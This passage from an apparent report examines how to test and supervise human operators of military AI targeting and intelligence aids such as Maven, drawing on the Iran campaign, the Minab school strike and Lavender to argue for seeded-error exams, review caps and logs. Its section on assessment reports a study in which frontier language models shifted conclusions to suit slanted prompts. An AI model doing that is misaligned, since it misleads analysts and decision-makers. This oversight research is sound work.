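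|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |

These examinations fail many good operators. An operator whose true miss rate is half the 10% limit has only about a 22% chance of passing the version that allows no mistakes, and about a 32% chance of passing the version that allows one. To have an 80% chance of catching all 29, an operator needs a true miss rate of about 0.8%, far below the limit. Longer tests that allow more mistakes are fairer, but they take more time.

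The test also needs a limit on wrongful rejections. If the operator rejects no more than two of 30 correct recommendations, the examiner can be 95% confident that the operator's wrongful rejection rate is below 20%. The operator in the launcher example, who rejected 5% of true flags, would pass this part about 81% of the time.

The launcher example required a wrongful acceptance rate of about 1.9% for a strike, so the 2% row roughly applies. That examination uses 149 seeded errors and 30 correct flags, which take about 30 hours at ten minutes each. The 10% version takes about 10 hours.

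### Making the test errors resemble real ones

The calculation treats the seeded errors as a random sample of the errors the operator will meet in service. If the examiner leaves out the decoys from the launcher example, which made up 5% of the false flags, an operator who catches every error except the decoys will pass an examination of any length but let through 5% of errors in the field. The best test material is therefore the model's own recent mistakes, especially those that somebody missed. This is a good reason to keep the repository that Probasco and colleagues propose, although it will still leave out mistakes that nobody has discovered.

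The examiner should also include vehicles that the model failed to box and count them separately, because in the Berlin experiments practice with one kind of error did not help with the other.

Errors should also appear in the examination about as often as they do in service. That is easy in the launcher example, where about 85% of the flags are false. But if an aid is wrong only 5% of the time, a realistic examination with 149 errors needs 2,980 recommendations and takes almost 500 hours. Making errors more frequent shortens the test, but it also makes the operator more alert than on an ordinary shift.

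One way around this is to seed errors into ordinary work. Airports test their security screeners this way, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. An analyst who met five seeded errors a week would reach 29 in about six weeks and 149 in about 30. A fake target nomination that gets into a real strike plan could kill someone, so the software would have to withdraw each one as soon as the analyst answered, before anyone else could see it. If the unit can't guarantee that, it should seed errors only in exercises.

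### Pooling results across a crew

Five operators can split the test, taking 30 seeded errors each. If they catch all 150, the unit can claim an average miss rate below 2%, but it can't claim that rate for each operator. A crew with one member who misses 8% of errors and four who never miss has an average miss rate of 1.6% and about an 8% chance of catching all 150. The average is the right figure if the software distributes flags evenly, but if the weak member works alone on Tuesday nights, the miss rate on those nights is 8%.

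Pooling also fails if all five analysts get the same 30 images. A decoy that fools one analyst will probably fool the others, so the crew has sampled only 30 of the model's errors. Each analyst should get different images.

To certify a unit, the examiner can test the whole chain by feeding in wrong nominations at the start and counting how many the commander approves. This count reflects any benefit from second opinions without assuming they are independent. The test also reveals problems that testing operators individually would miss, such as a staff that repeats the first analyst's opinion.

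### What should end a qualification

An operator's score applies to one model in one set of conditions, so a change in either can invalidate it.

| Change | Why the old score may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model makes different mistakes | The seeded-error examination, with the new version's errors |
| New theatre, season or sensor | Distribution shift brings unfamiliar errors, and the base rate changes | The examination with local images, and the unit's certification |
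| New confidence setting | A lower setting shows more doubtful flags, and a higher one hides more real targets | The part of the examination that covers the added errors |
| Time without practice | The operator forgets the model's weaknesses and loses manual skill | A short test, then the full examination if the operator does badly |

A change to the confidence setting is the easiest of these to overlook because it requires no installation. A headquarters that wants more targets can lower the minimum score at which the software draws a box around a vehicle, and its analysts then have to judge vehicles that the software never showed them during the examination.

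New versions are the hardest to keep up with. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that generative models change so often that testing them once before deployment is no longer enough. It also notes that the Pentagon now requires adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release. If a version lasts three months, each operator would spend 120 hours a year, or 15 working days, on the 30-hour examination. Seeding five errors a week is too slow, because an operator would need 30 weeks to reach 149 errors and the version would be replaced after 13.

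A unit can save some of this effort by running the old and new versions on the same archive of checked images. Suppose this shows that a fifth of the new version's errors are ones the old version did not make. An operator who qualified at 2% on the old version could take a short test of 29 of these new errors and catch them all. The operator's rate of missed errors would then be below about 2% on the four-fifths that both versions make and below 10% on the rest, so the overall rate could still be as high as 3.6%. This is good enough for many tasks, but not for the strike. For strikes, the simplest remedy is to keep using the old version until enough operators have qualified on the new one. The unit then goes without any improvement the new version brings to strikes, and the supplier must agree to keep the old version running.

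### How pilots and gun crews qualify

Civil aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under US rules, a pilot needs a separate rating for each type of jet. Outside airline service, a jet's captain must have passed a check in that type within the past 24 months and a check in any jet or multi-crew aircraft within the past 12. To carry passengers, the pilot must also have made three take-offs and three landings in the past 90 days. A scheme for qualifying operators to use decision aids could copy the separate rating, the yearly check and the requirement for recent practice.

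The intervals themselves would not transfer. A type of jet stays much the same for years, and its manufacturer can tell pilots what has changed, but nobody can list what has changed in the parameters of a retrained model. A jet also handles the same way in different regions, while a model may not perform equally well in all of them.

A closer example is the US Army's gunnery scheme, which Stafford (2017), in *Digital Gunnery*, proposed as a model for training on the Army's digital command system. Tank crews work through a series of twelve exercises called tables, a system that grew out of standard programmes the Army set up after the Second World War, according to DVIDS's *Cold Gunnery Qualification Tables see Hot Rounds and Scores*. Crews also go through such a sequence when their equipment changes. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army’s 4th Battalion, 1st Field Artillery Regiment certifies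 crews* describes a battalion that received a new version of its howitzer. Its soldiers took individual skill tests, trained in simulators, practised on the vehicle, then fired live rounds under evaluation.

Two features of gunnery are worth copying. Defense One's *'Moneyball' for gun crews* (2024) reports that officers in one division found a use for Table Three, a practice stage without live ammunition that many soldiers consider unimportant: leaders can tell from its results which crews will fail the qualification at Table Six. A short seeded-error test might likewise show who isn't ready for the 30-hour one. The second feature is that crews can't reshoot Table Six. Retakes would seriously weaken an examination of decision-aid operators. If 1,000 operators with a 10% wrongful acceptance rate each took the 29-error test once, about 47 would pass by luck, and with three tries each about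 135 would.

Gunnery tests are easy to score because everyone can see whether the round hit the target. Testing analysts requires images whose contents someone has already verified, and there may be very few of these for camouflaged enemy equipment.

### Schemes that existed in 2026

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government and manages the development of Maven's vision models, began its GEOINT Responsible AI Training in spring 2024, with separate courses for developers and users. Probasco and colleagues call the programme an early leader in qualifying users. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly* describes a final exercise in which students join a team investigating a troubled model, with a plot twist in each of three rounds. At the time, the course was compulsory in one directorate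 and optional elsewhere, and officials hoped to turn it into a formal certification. NGA also asks participants to sign a pledge to use AI responsibly. The pledge and the exercise may encourage good habits, but neither measures how many of a model's incorrect detections an analyst accepts.

The Army already has a stricter arrangement for DIEE, a program soldiers use to work with targeting imagery. According to the U.S. Army's *Fort Sill working to install new digital imaging program*, soldiers who qualify to NGA's standards must keep passing practical exercises, and the Army tracks each of them by name. An equivalent register for Maven would let a commander see who had qualified on which version.

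The Army offers courses on Maven itself. DVIDS's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026) lists a two-hour overview for senior leaders, a six-hour course for basic operators and a 40-hour course for people who build applications. When instructors visited a unit in Puerto Rico that June, the operator course focused on maps and data layers. The account mentions no qualifying examination.

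USAREUR-AF's *Post-Test — SL 4B* (2026) is a draft examination for artillery staff. It carries the name of US Army Europe and Africa, but it is marked unofficial, and there is no confirmation that the command uses it. Candidates have 30 minutes and need 80% to pass. Some questions are good. In one, a report places an important vehicle inside a watched area, but Maven's alert has not fired, and the answer key warns candidates not to treat the missing alert as proof that the vehicle is absent. However, candidates only describe what they would do, and never accept or reject a recommendation. They can also pass with wrong answers to four of the ten multiple-choice questions, including the one about approving fire with day-old coordination data.

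The Marine Corps requires every Marine to take a 45-minute online AI course by 31 December 2026. A spokesman said the course would promote awareness rather than technical expertise, and Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026) reports that more advanced courses are in development. The Corps also encourages commands to name someone to lead the introduction of Maven, but Terrill mentions no operator qualification to go with the new accounts.

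The research organisation RAND has proposed AI certificates that Air Force personnel could accumulate over a career. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, reports that RAND found little assessment of such certificates in the military and wants pilot programmes first. A pilot could give certificate holders and other airmen the same seeded-error examination and compare their scores.

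## Supervising decision aids when operations move fast

Passing an examination shows that an operator can catch errors in a test. During an operation, the crew also has to control how it uses the decision aid from hour to hour. No armed force appears to have published the procedure its crews follow with Maven, so the procedure described here is a proposal based on how these aids fail.

### A crew's tasks during a shift

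Suppose five analysts and a commander are reviewing vehicles that software flags for possible strikes. Before the shift, the commander writes down where the crew may use the software and for what. "Vehicles on open ground in these two valleys, in daylight" is a usable limit because an analyst can reject a flag in a town without arguing about whether it looks right.

The commander also sets the confidence threshold (the minimum score for a flag), which largely determines the workload. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, four analysts can review 24 an hour. If 40 arrive an hour, 128 are waiting after eight hours, which is more than five hours' work, and the crew will be tempted to click faster. The commander should raise the threshold or shrink the area until the crew can keep up. Either change loses some real targets, but the commander knows about that loss, whereas nobody notices the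 wrong targets that get through a hurried review.

The crew then agrees who checks what. One analyst can judge the vehicle in the image while another finds out how old the supporting records are, which sensor they came from, and whether civilians are nearby. The fifth analyst watches a sample of the footage that the software did not flag. The list should also state what the software does not check. If nobody knows whether the software compares old records with new imagery, the analysts may all assume that it does.

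The crew logs every acceptance and rejection, and the time spent on each, because the pattern can reveal a tired analyst. If an analyst rejected 30 of the first 60 flags and only 5 of the last 60, either the flags improved or the analyst stopped checking. A colleague can find out which by rechecking some of the accepted flags. Logs also matter after a strike. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the Pentagon, when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

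Finally, the crew should decide before the shift when it will stop using the aid, because nobody wants to stop mid-shift. Bad weather is an obvious reason to stop. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as poor visibility. The models have changed since then, but a drop that large is a good reason to stop when fog comes in, unless tests of the current version show that it works well in fog. The crew should also stop if errors repeat, the second source is lost, or the queue keeps growing. Any analyst should be able to stop the aid, but only the commander should restart it.

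### The reported pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The American air and missile campaign, Operation Epic Fury, is the largest known test of these aids. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. The military reportedly also used AI to assess whether strikes were legal, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute.

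Journalists and analysts have repeated four figures about the pace of this work, and some are much firmer than others.

| Figure | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on 2 March | Official count of targets struck |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, in May | Official count |
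| 5,000 targets a day | Unnamed intelligence officials quoted in a book | Claimed capacity, with no official confirmation |
| About 20 people matching a cell of over 2,000 | A study of US Army exercises | An exercise result, not a count from Iran |

Caine's statement in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* gives the number of targets US forces struck, but not how many of them Maven proposed. War on the Rocks, citing the Washington Post, reports that Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. No official has confirmed that number.

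Stanley said the operation used Maven to conduct strike missions against "13,000 targets in 38 days", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The article also calls these 13,000 airstrikes, but targets and airstrikes are different quantities because a single target can take several missiles. The operation averaged about 342 targets a day, roughly a third of the first day's pace.

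The figure of 5,000 targets a day comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which summarises an excerpt, traces it to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They said that computer vision had raised the number from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had then raised it fivefold. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* attributes the fivefold gain to one anonymous official and describes it as an increase in targeting speed. Nobody has identified a day on which US forces struck 5,000 targets.

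The starting figure of under 100 targets a day is also doubtful. War on the Rocks says the pace in Iran was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If "more than double" means two or three times, US forces were striking several hundred targets a day in 2003, long before Maven existed. The officials may have meant the output of a single targeting cell.

The staffing figure comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, which CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* examines. The passage that CSIS quotes compares the corps with the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Tech Brew then wrote that AI "apparently" reduces the team to about 20 in Iran, which seems to apply the exercise figure to a war. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets in that war.

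### Review time per target

Twenty is therefore an assumption, but a useful one for estimating how long each review could take. Twenty reviewers on duty at all times provide 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes of work a day. That allows about 29 minutes per target if there are 1,000 targets, and under six if there are 5,000.

| Targets a day | 20 reviewers always on duty | 20 reviewers in total, on 12-hour shifts |
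|---|---|---|
| 342, the campaign's average | 84 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 | under 6 minutes | under 3 minutes |

Keeping 20 people on duty at all times takes 60 people on eight-hour shifts, so the last column may be closer to what a small cell could manage. All the figures assume that reviewers do nothing else and that one person reviews each target. If two people check each target separately, each reviewer has half as much time per target.

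The 29-minute figure applies better to later days, when staffs had to find new targets while the war went on, than to that first Saturday. Caine said that months, and in some cases years, of planning and refinement had gone into the target set, according to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. Planners therefore had far more than half an hour for each first-day target, which makes the campaign's worst known mistake harder to blame on time pressure.

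### The school in Minab

That mistake was the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, KEYT reports. An unnamed official said that by 12 March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026).

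The Pentagon has not released the full findings. Investigators submitted theirs to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. In May the head of Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. More than 120 days after the strike, AP (2026) noted that there was still no final accounting. In October advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since the elections. The House committee's draft of the defence act would give the Pentagon 30 days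 after completing the report to hand it over, so the Pentagon could delay that deadline by calling the inquiry unfinished.

Most of the public detail therefore comes from a Bloomberg investigation that quotes more than two dozen unnamed current and former officials. NDTV, The Straits Times and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* all repeat its account, so their agreement adds little confirmation.

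The best-supported cause is an outdated database entry. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval unit of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. But an analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, also describes the missed note and the separate systems.

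NDTV, citing a New York Times report, adds that targeting officials used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and playground, which were there by 2018. Perhaps the image was older than reported, or the officials did not recognise what it showed.

Several human checks could have caught the error. Intelligence officers are expected to verify old target data with newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Either nobody did this for Minab or the check failed. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming attack had shortened the time for finalising targets. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm prevention staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist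 reviewed the site, and no rule required a review.

One specialist spending ten minutes on each target would need about 21 working days to look at 1,000 targets, and ten specialists would need about two days. Ten minutes might well have been enough to notice a football pitch in a recent commercial image.

Maven's role is less clear. According to officials cited by NDTV, the site was entered into Maven with other potential targets and was among those the system recommended for the first day. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

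Both accounts can be true, because software can work as its supplier intended while its users rely on it for a check it does not make. The reporting does not show that a model mistook a school for a base. It also does not establish that an AI system decided to attack a school, a point that The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also stresses. The reporting leaves open whether Maven's recommendation put the site on the first day's list or a planner would have listed it anyway. Outdated data also contributed to the Belgrade embassy bombing, long before such aids existed.

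If the officials are right, however, the staff showed automation bias by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was sound, an error people can make even when the software has no fault.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The mission did not need to determine what role AI played to reach this conclusion.

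### The dispute over Lavender

Two years earlier, Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza had raised the question of how much time operators spend on review. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. A check of a sample had found that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the person was a man.

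The army denied this. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its analysts had to examine every target independently.

The two sides disagree mainly about what analysts did before an attack. They disagree less about the software than it seems, because a database that cross-references sources can also rank people. In December 2024 the Washington Post reported that the army had previously required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the newspaper that some troops had attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. These accounts support the officers' claim that checks weakened, but they also come from unnamed people. The army has not published logs showing how long reviews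 took, so the 20-second figure is one officer's account and can't be treated as an average.

The content of the reported check is more worrying than its length. Confirming that the target is a man catches women whom the software has wrongly marked, but not a man who has the wrong phone or shares a militant's name. A model trained on male militants will probably make most of its mistakes about men.

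The pace of operations did not require 20-second reviews, so an army that gave its reviewers only that long would have been choosing to do so. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 1,000 targets in under six hours. With 20 reviewers on duty at all times, the army could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 people and finished in about 13 days. Even ten minutes may be far too little to establish that someone is a combatant.

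### Where the saved time goes

Critics of these aids argue that fast processing turns human review into a formality. Hehir warns that officers could approve a partly invented intelligence assessment in seconds, and that the growing number of targets overloads the people who check them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that forces may give up human consideration for speed as these tools become normal.

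Defenders reply that the software removes drudgery. In an interview that CSIS quotes, Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, recalled that staff used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Stanley told his audience that he wants machines to process the data quickly, people to supply context and judgment, and each to check the other for mistakes.

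Cukor's percentages provide a test of whether that happens. Suppose a case takes 120 minutes by hand, including just under four minutes of analysis, so an analyst finishes four cases in an eight-hour shift. Software then cuts the collecting to ten minutes. If the analyst still handles four cases, that leaves 110 minutes to analyze each one. If headquarters sends 40 cases, the analyst has two minutes for each, about half as long as before. The analyst has the same analysis time per case as before at about 35 cases per shift.

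If analysis takes 3% of the work, then even software that collected all the data instantly would let the same staff handle only about 33 times as many cases before they had less time to analyze each one. This limit does not depend on the invented ten minutes. The claimed rise from under 100 targets a day to 5,000 is at least 50-fold, so the same number of people would have less time to analyze each target than before, and Maven's appeal is that it needs fewer people. Cukor was speaking loosely, so 33 is a rough limit, but the conclusion would change only if analysis had taken 2% of the work or less.

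In a 2026 US exercise in Morocco, the staff evidently used the time they saved to fire sooner. An Army officer told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that his team had made a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target. By Cukor's percentages, the analysis alone would once have taken four or five minutes, though the comparison is loose because the two men were describing different jobs.

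Operators may have a good reason to act without reading a second report. Armies want to decide faster than the enemy does, and a missile launcher may drive away while somebody reads. The law sets no explicit limit on where commanders may use AI in reaching decisions to kill, as Lyngaas (2026) explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

Hegseth answers the critics that "humans make decisions". That is probably true, but it doesn't meet the objection, because the officer with 20 seconds also made a decision. The defenders are right about what the software makes possible, but nothing in it prevents a headquarters from using all the extra capacity to produce more targets, and the critics are right about what happens then. The evidence on Iran is incomplete because the Pentagon has published the number of targets but no review times, rejection rates or error rates.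 However, it cut its civilian-harm staff while the pace rose, which at least suggests that it did not use the extra capacity for checking.

### Caps, second checks and slower rules

The most direct remedy is a cap on how many targets one reviewer may handle. At 12 minutes per target, the limit is 40 in an eight-hour shift, and 20 reviewers on duty round the clock could clear 2,400 a day. That would not have slowed even the first day in Iran. To clear 5,000 a day, a headquarters would need 42 reviewers on duty, or about 125 qualified people. A cap therefore requires either more staff or letting targets wait, and some of those will have moved by the time somebody reviews them. A cap also guarantees only that reviewers have time. They can still spend 20 seconds on each target, which is one more reason to log review times and seed errors into the queue.

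A second check that adds ten minutes to each of 1,000 targets a day takes 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Two people who look at the same old database entry will also both approve the target. Units can save time by reserving the second check for cases where a mistake is most likely or most harmful, such as any building and any record that nobody has updated for a year. The second reviewer should start from a recent image without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

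Software can do some of this work. After Minab, Palantir reportedly added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence for facts that would disqualify a target. It could compare the date of every record with the newest image, which a tired analyst might forget to do. But it can't find a note in a system it isn't connected to, and it may strengthen the belief that led staff astray, that Maven will flag any problem. The crew should use the feature in addition to the human check.

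Rules that slow down irreversible acts would have the greatest effect on a case like Minab. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack with no time to plan. A headquarters could build that distinction into its procedure. For a fixed site on a prepared list, it would require an image from the past month and a civilian-harm specialist's signature, and would drop the target from the first wave if either was missing. For a launcher about to fire, the ordinary review would be enough.

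This could lead to deaths on the attacker's side. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and if 50 of the 1,000 sites had failed the check, Iran might have launched missiles from some of those left standing. But a planner without a recent image of a site doesn't know that it is a military target, so they can't assume that sparing it is dangerous. Commanders in a hurry will also be tempted to call every target urgent. A higher headquarters should therefore count how often each unit uses the exception, and ask for the images afterwards.

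## Decision aids in intelligence analysis

An intelligence analyst who judges that a foreign general is losing influence may never find out whether that was true, whereas a crew that approves a strike can usually find out from later imagery whether it hit a launcher or a lorry. The analyst's sources may be lying, or repeating what somebody wanted them to hear. The answer may take years to come out, if it ever does, and by then the analyst has changed jobs and the agency has replaced the model. Meanwhile, other analysts have cited the analyst's report, so an error in it can pass through several more documents before anyone acts on it.

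These conditions make it almost impossible to measure an analyst's wrongful acceptance rate from ordinary work. As in the operators' examination, showing that the rate is below 10% requires at least 29 errors by the model, all of which the analyst caught. If the model is wrong in one judgment in ten, and events eventually settle a third of all judgments, the agency would need about 870 judgments. An analyst who writes 12 a year would take more than 70 years to produce them.

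Analysts who rarely learn whether a tool was right have to judge it by other signs. Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, collected incidents in which people gained or lost trust in an AI tool, and found that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors. If analysts can't see how well a tool performs, explainability probably counts for more, which is worrying because a wrong answer can come with a clear explanation.

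Checking a report against its sources is much easier than establishing whether it is true. Anyone with access to the sources can do it the same day, so supervision should concentrate on that check.

### Reliance at each stage

| Stage | What a model does | What the analyst can check | Defensible reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection tasking | Proposes where to send aircraft, satellites or human sources | Whether the plan reaches the priority places in time | For draft plans |
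| Triage | Ranks incoming reports | The top of the list and a sample from the bottom | For the reading order |
| Translation | Turns foreign speech and text into English | Very little without knowing the language | For choosing what a linguist should read |
| Summarising | Condenses many reports into a page | Each sentence against its source | For finding reports, not for citing them |
| Assessment | Drafts a judgment and alternatives | The evidence and the reasoning | For suggesting explanations and objections |
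| Warning | Tracks indicators and forecasts an attack | The indicators | For counting indicators, not for the forecast |

An analyst supervising collection tasking can compare a proposed route with a map, which makes the job look easier than it is. *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (2024) attributes much of the difficulty of planning routes for intelligence collection to the disparity between locations and to timing restrictions. An analyst has to weigh both when checking a plan, and an experiment on a similar task suggests that people do this badly.

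Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, gave 247 online participants a civilian version of a route-planning task, in which they sent delivery lorries to regions worth different amounts of money. Each participant saw four maps, each with a plan proposed by a different "bot". The plans earned 100%, 80%, 60% and 40% of the best possible total, and participants could revise them without a time limit. Participants trusted the worst bot less than the perfect one, so they had noticed some difference between them, but they still did significantly worse with each of the three flawed bots than with the perfect one.

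Frame and colleagues suspect that people stayed too close to the proposed plan. That is plausible, but nobody planned without a bot, and a perfect plan also helps people by giving them the answer. A better measure is how much participants' checking improved the plans. If the four bots appeared equally often, someone who accepted every plan unchanged would have scored 70%. Participants averaged between 72.5% and 76.9% on the four maps, so if the two scores are comparable, they improved the plans by only a few points.

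Participants who said they were familiar with algorithms trusted the bots more and scored lower (familiarity correlated with accuracy at −0.34). So did those who said they knew route planning (−0.23). The participants were online workers who rated their own familiarity, and those who claimed one kind usually claimed the other. Still, an agency shouldn't excuse staff from testing just because they say they know the software.

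The choice of which human source to task is harder to check than the choice of a route. *Enhancing intelligence source performance management through two-stage stochastic programming* proposes a model for choosing sources that records counterintelligence concerns about each one as a yes-or-no flag. The paper recommends that future versions use something like a probability instead, and that agencies test the model in simulations or war games before using it.

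A model that learns from past successes where to collect intelligence can keep sending collectors to the same places. The agency then gets no reports from other places, so its records seem to confirm that nothing happens there. The agency could reserve one flight in 20 for places the model ranks low, to check for activity there.

Triage of written reports has the same blind spot as the sorting of imagery. An opponent can also manipulate it by learning which phrases send a report to the top of the list and supplying them. The way a model's advice is displayed can also change what an analyst does with it. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don’t Know*, studied this during a fellowship at the US National Intelligence University. Members of the public looked at invented film posters and decided which films to produce, as a stand-in for analysts deciding whether to accept a product. An AI gave its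 advice either in words ("likely") or as a percentage. Hood gave some participants irrelevant tips before a comprehension test to make them feel like non-experts. These participants accepted more of the AI's recommendations when the format changed between practice and the real task.

The film task had popular answers but no correct ones, so the result shows that the format influenced people, not that it misled them. It is still a good reason to retest analysts after redesigning the screen, even if the model behind it is the same.

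Hood's second set of experiments was closer to real work. Experienced professionals counted details in images and texts, such as four-door cars in a photograph. They were more accurate when the AI displayed detailed results from six algorithms, although they didn't rely more on its answer. They were also more accurate when they could choose the level of detail, whichever level they chose. However, the algorithms were fictitious. The detailed version also left people to find the AI's preferred answer in a table of statistics, and that extra effort may have helped more than the explanation did.

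Translation is the stage that analysts are least able to check. A translation that drops a "not" still reads well in English. Translating the text back into the original language is a weak test, because the same model can repeat its mistake in reverse. A model can also translate every word of "the wedding is on Thursday" correctly without conveying that the speakers mean an ambush. Machine translation is fine for deciding which 20 of 2,000 intercepts a linguist should read, but the linguist should translate any sentence that a judgment depends on.

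A summary is easier to check because the sources are in English and the analyst can open them, but opening them all takes time. If a summary of 40 reports omits an important caveat from one of them, an analyst who opens eight at random has a 20% chance of opening that one. It is better to start with the reports that support the main conclusion. That won't reveal a contradictory report that the summary left out, so the analyst should also search the original reports for evidence against the conclusion.

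When analysts assess evidence, better access to facts doesn't guarantee a better conclusion. Nelson, in *Are Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs) the Missing Component in Cognitive Warfare?*, tested Sphinx, a tool that helps surveillance operators apply structured methods for weighing evidence. The published variances imply that operators detected 24 of 80 essential facts without the tool and 57 of 80 with it. But the number who reached the correct solution did not rise significantly, and was only six out of ten even in the best group. Each group had only ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

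Language models used in assessment can also shift their conclusions to suit the prompt. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 frontier models on data analysis, measuring how often they reached correct conclusions and how far their conclusions moved when the prompt pushed in one direction. The models that were most often right under neutral conditions were often among the easiest to push. An agency that picks the model with the best benchmark score may therefore get one that produces the conclusions a minister's staff hoped for.

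Analysts can test whether the slant of a question affects a model's conclusion by asking the question in two separate conversations, each slanted towards a different answer. If the conclusion changes, it has no value as a judgment, although the arguments on each side may still be worth reading. If the conclusion stays the same, it may still be wrong.

Feedback is worst for attack warnings, because a successful warning can look like a false alarm. Suppose a model warns of an invasion, the threatened country mobilises, and the attacker backs down. If developers label that warning as an error and retrain the model, it will learn not to warn in cases where warning worked. Before the case goes into the training data, somebody has to judge why the attack didn't come, and often nobody will know.

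### What Directive 203 requires of a model's draft

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues standards for analytic reports that the 18 US intelligence agencies share. The standards date from 2007 and are set out in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* lists June 2023 as the latest approval.

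The directive does not mention AI. It applies to every analytic product, so a report drafted by a language model must meet the same standards as one written by a person. Analysts and the heads of their agencies are responsible for compliance. Analysis must be objective, timely, independent of politics and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, and those on sourcing, uncertainty and alternatives are the hardest for a model's draft to meet.

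The directive requires a report to describe the quality and credibility of its sources. Relevant factors include a source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and the possibility of deception. A model is not a source in this sense, so citing "the summarising tool" would not show the reader who observed what. But the directive also requires reports to identify their methods. If a model selected 200 of 20,000 reports for an analyst to read, the reader arguably needs to know.

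An intelligence report must take its terms for likelihood from a fixed scale, on which "unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. Confidence is separate and describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. A report must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" breaks the rule. A language model could easily write that sentence, since many people do, but simple software could catch it.

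Software can't catch the more serious violation, which is using "likely" without any basis. The model may have written the word because it is common in such sentences. The analyst has to estimate a probability from the evidence, explain what makes it uncertain, and then check whether the model's word matches the estimate. The directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence, so the analyst has no scale for checking those terms.

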